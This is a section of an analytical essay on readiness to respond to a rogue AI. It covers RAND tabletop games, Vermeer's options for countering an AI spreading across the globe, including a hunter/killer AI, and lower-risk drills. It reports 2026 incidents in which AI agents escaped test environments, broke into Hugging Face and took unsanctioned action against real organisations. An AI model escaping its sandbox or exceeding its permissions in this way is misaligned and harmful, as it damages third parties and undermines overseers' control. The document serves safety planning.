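RAND has since combined observations from 26 games, run between June 2025 and February 2026, in which technical control over AI might collapse along with economic stability and public trust. Two of the five scenarios dealt with energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and the others were called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. These games, too, collected the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought they would need. They cover many more kinds of crisis than Robot Insurgency, but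 lists of what players thought they would need still don't measure response time.

The trouble with attribution recurs in a different scenario. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series also includes seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference and to decide on a response in time for it to matter. RAND recommends clarifying legal authorities and forming partnerships with AI developers before a crisis.

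Such games may benefit their players most. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. An official who has already argued about whether to isolate a data centre may need less time to decide the next time. That would shorten C, though nobody has measured by how much.

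### An AI built to hunt another AI

The players' uncertainty about how to counterattack was reasonable, because the known options are poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three of them that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He considers only the extreme case of a rogue AI that is spreading around the globe and threatens catastrophe. He excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks they would probably be critical to any overall strategy.

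Two of the options for countering a rogue AI are blunt. Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics on the ground, but in Vermeer's illustrative calculation it would take about 150 to produce a strong enough pulse over a tenth of the world's land, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would be very difficult because it has so many redundant routes. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

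The third option is specialised AI, which Vermeer thinks is relatively more likely to work but "highly speculative". He describes two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread through the same systems to find and remove the rogue AI.

A hunter would need to break into computers and stay there, defeat an adaptable opponent, and remain under human control or share human aims. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible. An AI that has to wait for approval could lose to one that doesn't, and an AI free enough to win might become a second problem. The same dilemma applies to Byrnes's argument about AI that defends people without asking them.

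The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, whereas a rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered and defended machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits on the hunter's freedom, provided that more computing power makes such an AI more capable. This is an argument for a restrained developer to keep chips that it can redirect.

Vermeer is less convincing on the first requirement. He thinks it reasonable to assume that defenders would have the necessary hacking skill, because the rogue AI would presumably have it. But the rogue AI's skill shows only that the skill is possible. A developer that kept hacking out of training might need days or weeks to add it, and in Qu's experiments some models that had mastered every component never learned to combine them. The assumption is safer for a developer with a finished, locked model such as Mythos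 5, although even it has never had to fight another AI for control of a machine.

The hunter is therefore a case of non-acquisition. Nobody has built one, so there is nothing to decay, and a developer that listed it among its emergency options would be relying on something that still needs research. Building it in advance would mean creating self-spreading software with advanced attack skills, which is close to what it is supposed to stop. Testing it would be risky too. Vermeer credits the idea of digital vermin to his colleague Edward Geist, who originally conceived of digital organisms that escaped from a simulation into real computers.

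### What the companies rehearse

AI companies also run exercises, though outsiders know little about them. An Axios report that the news site Ya Libnan reposted in autumn 2026 describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately working through the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They expect a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders say a major event will come within six to twelve months.

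Axios reports that the companies go through worst cases, but that the work "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress", because executives want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. It also reports that most cybersecurity professionals see using AI against rogue AI as the only answer to dangerous open-weight models. If so, the industry expects to need a technical response, but Axios's account of the exercises includes little about how it would produce one.

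Companies have good reasons to keep technical drills secret, so there may be more of them than the reporting suggests. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. Political preparation also helps a reserve if it leads to agreement on who may unlock a model and when, but a plan for dealing with public anger after the event doesn't help with that.

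### When practice causes the harm

A realistic crisis drill, unlike a discussion, is risky because it lets a model use the dangerous skill. Several such tests affected real systems in 2026. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that in July OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find information they could use in the test. Anthropic and Meta then looked for similar cases of their own and found some.

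The dates are useful because they come from a real failure to notice a problem, and they give a detection delay that no tabletop exercise would have produced. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, eight days after the start. A rogue AI that doubled its number of copies every two days would have 16 times as many by then.

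The frequency of such incidents varied widely. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems, or about one per 47,000 runs. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times, and that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs (about 8%).

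Small risks add up over many runs. If the runs are independent, 10,000 of them at Anthropic's rate would carry about a 19% risk of at least one incident, and ten at the institute's rate would carry about a 57% risk. Independence is a generous assumption, since one faulty set-up can affect many runs. Anthropic's runs should have been sealed off, and the incidents happened because someone had set up the environment wrongly. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. The difference in isolation probably explains a good part of the gap between the two rates, but not all of it can be attributed to isolation because the models and tasks also differed.

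Stopping the tests also had a downside. The UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams worked on the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. On METR's trend, the length of task that the best models can handle grows about 1.5-fold in two months, so an evaluator that stops measuring for that long returns to noticeably stronger models.

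Supporters of practice can point out that the incidents did limited damage and exposed weaknesses that developers could then fix. A company that had never run such tests would have learned only in a real crisis that its detection was slow. Supporters of restraint can reply that the damage was limited partly by luck. In the institute's most serious case, a person noticed what an agent was attempting and refused to go along with it. Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether test environments improve faster than models' ability to escape them, and one summer's incidents are too few to establish a trend.

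Testing and training also carry different risks. Operators learn from a drill, but a frozen model retains nothing from it. If the developer then trains the model on records of the drill, the model gets better at the skill the developer chose to hold back. A developer can therefore give its staff a lot of practice without making the model more dangerous, as long as it keeps those records out of training.

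### Ways to stay ready at lower risk

A restrained developer has safer options than practising on real targets. It can run isolated drills, time how long it takes to lift a restriction, build tools in advance, agree on who may act, or allow some defensive use. How much time each option saves depends on which step is slowest. The table returns to the invented case of the locked model, in which the decision takes two days, permission three, connection two, the chips one and work on the model two. Prepared tools cut connection to half a day, a rehearsed procedure cuts work on the model to one day, and an agreed rule for when to act cuts the decision to half a day.

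| Preparation (all times invented) | Days until the response starts |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Rehearsed model procedure | 7 |
| Prepared tools | 5.5 |
| Permission agreed in advance | 4 |
| Permission and tools | 4 |
| Permission, tools and rehearsed procedure | 3 |
| All of these, plus an agreed rule for when to act | 1.5 |

A developer that rehearses only the model procedure, the part under its own control, is no readier, because it still has to wait for permission from the network's owners. Once it has that permission in advance, better tools don't help until the work on the model gets faster too.

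In an isolated drill, the model and its operators respond to a staged intruder in a copy of a network that has no outside connection. This tests the model's skill and gives staff some operational experience. The rehearsal experiments, in which practice protected skills through later training, support this approach, as does the testing record. The AI Security Institute resumed most of its tests after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and rethinking how it designs evaluations. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends using permissions that operators can quickly revoke and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone.

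An isolated network used for drills is still a copy of a real one, and models can mistake one for the other. Help Net Security reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that it was on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. A model that made the same mistake in an emergency might treat a working hospital as part of a drill. Drills also cannot preserve a skill that the developer left out of the model, although a successful drill by human experts would at least produce the worked examples that later training needs.

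A timed test of lifting a restriction measures R directly. Someone gives the order without warning, and the clock stops only when the unlocked model has completed a set task in an isolated network. Counting the model as ready as soon as its filters are off would repeat the sealift exercise's error of counting faulty ships as ready. Much of the procedure involves no dangerous skill, so a developer can use a harmless task to check whether the right person answers the telephone and whether engineers can free the chips.

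No AI developer appears to have published such a test, so the evidence for it comes from ships and from the weeks that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 spent offline. A handful of successes would also prove less than one might think. After n successes in n independent tests, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 26% after ten tests and 10% after 30. A quarterly test would take more than seven years to reach 30, and both the model and the staff would have changed several times by then. Frequent tests of the separate steps, with an occasional test of the whole chain, seem a better use of the same effort.

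Preparing tools in advance preserves the complements to a model's capability. Changing only the test settings raised Opus 4.6's score on known vulnerabilities by 7.2 points, and the RAND players repeatedly asked for things that someone has to build beforehand, such as backup systems, secure communications and shutdown switches. Most of these are much less dangerous than a hunter AI. They also help against ordinary criminals, so they are useful even if no rogue AI appears. But tools need upkeep as models change, because software that helps one model can hinder another.

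Authority agreed in advance shortens both the decision and the wait for permission. All the RAND games with a rogue AI, the delays over Anthropic's models and the rules that govern nuclear tests point to permission as a major source of delay, so this measure has the best support on the list after actual use. But if a developer may enter other people's networks whenever its monitors report a rogue AI, a faulty monitor or a clever attacker could set off an intrusion through a false alarm. RAND's *Infinite Potential* games on economic disruption led to a proposal for emergency fiscal tools that governments authorise in advance and activate when job losses pass a threshold. Similar advance authority could work for responses that make sense whoever the attacker is. A hospital could agree now that a named developer may isolate the hospital's infected machines, while any counterattack would still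 need a decision at the time.

Limited defensive use, as in Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber, preserves more readiness than any of the other options, because real users discover missing tools and slow procedures that exercise designers did not anticipate. But it also gives up some of the restraint, and the experience it provides is specific to the work done. A team that spends a year finding and patching flaws learns a lot about flaws and maintainers, but it may never have removed an intruder that was trying to stay. It would still need the isolated network to practise that.
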